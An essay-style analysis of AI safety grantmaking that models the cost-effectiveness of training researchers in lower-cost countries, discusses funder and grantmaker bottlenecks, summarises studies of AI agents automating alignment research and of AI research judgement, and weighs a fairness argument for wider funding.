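value per dollar = (expected useful output + expected output on problems no one else would study) ÷ (salary + mentoring cost)

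In this example, where all numbers are illustrative, an established researcher costs $80,000 a year, needs no mentoring, and produces 80 units of output, or one unit per $1,000. A new researcher in a lower-cost country earns $12,000 a year. In the first year, the new researcher produces nothing useful and needs 100 hours of mentoring at $150 an hour, which brings the total cost to $27,000. In each later year, 20 hours of mentoring bring the cost to $15,000, and expected output is 30 units.

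After training, the new researcher produces two units per $1,000, twice as many as the established one, but has to make up for the first year. The table shows how long the new researcher's total output per dollar takes to catch up. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Years to catch up |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.8 |
| 10 extra units a year on problems no one else would study | 2.1 |
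| Half of new researchers leave after the first year | 4.6 |
| Both researchers also need $10,000 of compute a year | 5.2 |
| An hour of a mentor's time is worth $500 | 8.8 |
| The local salary is $24,000 | 14.0 |

If human research stops being useful in three years, training is the better choice only in the first two rows. If it stays useful for ten years, training is better in every row except the last. The date of powerful AI therefore decides many cases, but salaries and the value of a mentor's time can matter even more. A new researcher who costs $15,000 a year and produces 15 units or fewer will never catch up unless some of the work is on problems that others would ignore.

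Compute costs the same everywhere, so it weakens the case for funding the new researcher by making a low salary less of an advantage. Flights and conference fees would have the same effect.

The result is different for someone who already has the skills. Suppose an experienced researcher in the same country earns $18,000, needs 20 hours of advice a year and produces 30 units from the start. That is 1.43 units per $1,000 in the first year, compared with 1.00 for the established researcher. If each also gets $10,000 of compute, the lead shrinks to 0.97 against 0.89. On these numbers, a funder worried about time should look for experienced people outside the main cities before paying to train new researchers.

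The term for neglected problems is the hardest to estimate. If a mentor's hour is worth $500, an extra 10 units a year from this term cuts the wait from 8.8 years to 4.4. But the evidence that local researchers find what others miss is uneven. The term would be almost zero if an established team could get the same knowledge by hiring a consultant for a few thousand dollars. It could be far more than 10 if local researchers found a serious danger that no one else had thought to test for.

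### What if money is plentiful?

Widening the field may no longer take money from better uses, as the comparison so far assumes. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI safety portfolio in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. It describes its main constraint as staff time, and it also sees more promising projects than people to work on them. The shortage of grantmakers and the shortage of people to do the work have different implications for wider funding.

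A shortage of capable people is a reason to look for them in more places and train more of them. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient, was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. If the best projects already have enough money, it is fairer to compare a new researcher with the next best project. If that project produces only half a unit per $1,000, the new researcher in the basic example would catch up in 1.6 years instead of 2.8.

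A shortage of grantmakers favours large grants. A Coefficient grantmaker who directs $30 million a year and works 1,800 hours moves about $16,700 an hour. If the sample team's grant took 20 hours to investigate, the grantmaker would move about $9,900 an hour, compared with $100,000 an hour for a $20 million grant that took 200 hours. The small grant would need to do about ten times as much good per dollar to use the grantmaker's time equally well. But a $5 million grant to a regional organisation that chose the final recipients would also move $100,000 an hour if it took 50 hours. The shortage is therefore a good reason to delegate small grants rather than stop making them.

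People disagree about how severe the shortage of grantmakers is. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an occasional grant evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that such groups may be looking for other donors, waiting for Coefficient to review them, or able to spend more only on work below Coefficient's standard. He also said that Coefficient often hires generalists straight from university, but another commenter pointed out that his examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. If that is typical, hiring from more places could ease the shortage and bring in people who know other regions.

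Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving, which calls talent the bottleneck, is looking for founders using paid referrals, talent scouts, direct outreach and pitch days. As with regrantors, the number of new people the scouts reach will depend on where the scouts live and whom they know. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission, so an unknown applicant may get no reply.

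Even a willing funder may struggle to send money to researchers in some countries. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* says that people in every country can apply, but warns that sending money to India or Russia is close to impossible.

Plentiful money could also change what funders pay. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, complained in a 2025 talk, *How to spend 100x more on safety*, that funders base grants on a project's costs instead of its value. Under that practice, a team in a cheap city gets less than a team in an expensive one for the same work. Paying the cheaper team more would lower its output per dollar but might stop its best people from leaving.

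The money might not last, because so much of it depends on AI companies' share prices. When Austin Chen asked other people in the field about a crash in those prices, one reply was that safety funding might be worth much less afterwards, and another was that AI would probably be further from improving itself.

Slower AI progress would give newly trained researchers time to become useful, but the money to employ them would run out at the same time. Funders could guard against this by setting aside ten years of support for each researcher at the start, which would cost $150,000 at $15,000 a year.

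### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents could do some of it. The agents tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, privacy violations and social bias. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score on several benchmarks.

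The leading method for each failure also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favoured the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Anthropic pays its human researchers. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each would add $300 if the chip cost $4 an hour. The total of $1,260, excluding the cost of scoring the models,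 is about one day's pay for a researcher at Anthropic's rate.

One reading is that compute now matters more than headcount, because if agents can invent and test training methods this cheaply, a funder gains little by training more people to do the same and should buy compute and model access instead. Funding compute doesn't have to favour rich countries. Anthropic released the software that runs the agents, according to its *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, so a small team in Accra could use it without waiting years for a mentor. The savings would be smaller there, because a researcher on $12,000 a year costs about $6 an hour, only about 50% more than an agent. The team would also depend on a developer for its agents, which is a problem if it wants to study that developer's models.

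The other reading is that judgement is now the scarce input. People chose the benchmarks that defined what the agents should fix, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents have no target when a failure has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which they cite, warns that flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's mistakes through on tasks that are hard to supervise. Someone still has to notice that a model gives dangerous advice in Hausa and write a test for it. That test becomes more valuable if agents can then find a remedy in two days.

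The same person might be needed to check the remedy. The study rejected methods that damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. It measured these with English benchmarks, so a method that made the model worse in Hausa could have passed.

Two recent tests suggest that AI models have weaker research judgement than experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The model the paper highlights agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers later published. The models chose similar tasks and methods but rarely proposed the same concrete plans. Expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas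 appeared in no human paper, so the models were not simply finding good ideas that people had overlooked.

Neither test measured judgement about local harms. Both used established researchers' choices as the standard, so an outsider who was right about something the field had missed would also score badly. The results could equally support hiring more experienced people in Berkeley. The better evidence for local judgement is the joint testing exercise in which automated judges often disagreed with Kiswahili speakers.

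Each reading probably fits a different kind of work. Funders should now hesitate to pay people to invent training methods by hand for problems that have a good benchmark. If there isn't one, they should fund people who can recognise the harm and build the test. In the sample budget, that would mean spending more than $10,000 on fluent speakers and having the team devote more of its time to designing questions.

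### Fairness is a separate argument

The fairness argument doesn't depend on any of these calculations, just as the right to vote in a democracy doesn't depend on how efficiently someone would use it. Coefficient's measure of social return could include a Nigerian patient's better health, but it would leave out the value of letting Nigerians choose what to test.

Defenders of the fairness argument can also question the calculation of useful output, because someone must first decide how much a study of extinction risk is worth compared with a study of content moderators' working conditions. Donors and their staff now make most of those decisions.

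Critics reply that a catastrophe would harm people everywhere, so a donor who prevents one may do more for people in Lagos than a donor who funds a laboratory there. They can also object that researchers are not representatives. A computer scientist in Nairobi is unelected and may have little in common with a farmer in northern Kenya. If the aim is to give people a say, paid seats on a grant panel would do that more directly and cost less than funding a research career. A funder also cannot use fairness to decide whether poorer regions should get 2% of the budget or 40%.

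These objections are stronger against asking private safety charities to pay than against asking large developers, which earn money from users in these countries and expose those users to the risks. Money from developers can compromise researchers' independence, but a separate body could choose the grants, as the Meridian Institute once did for the AI Safety Fund.
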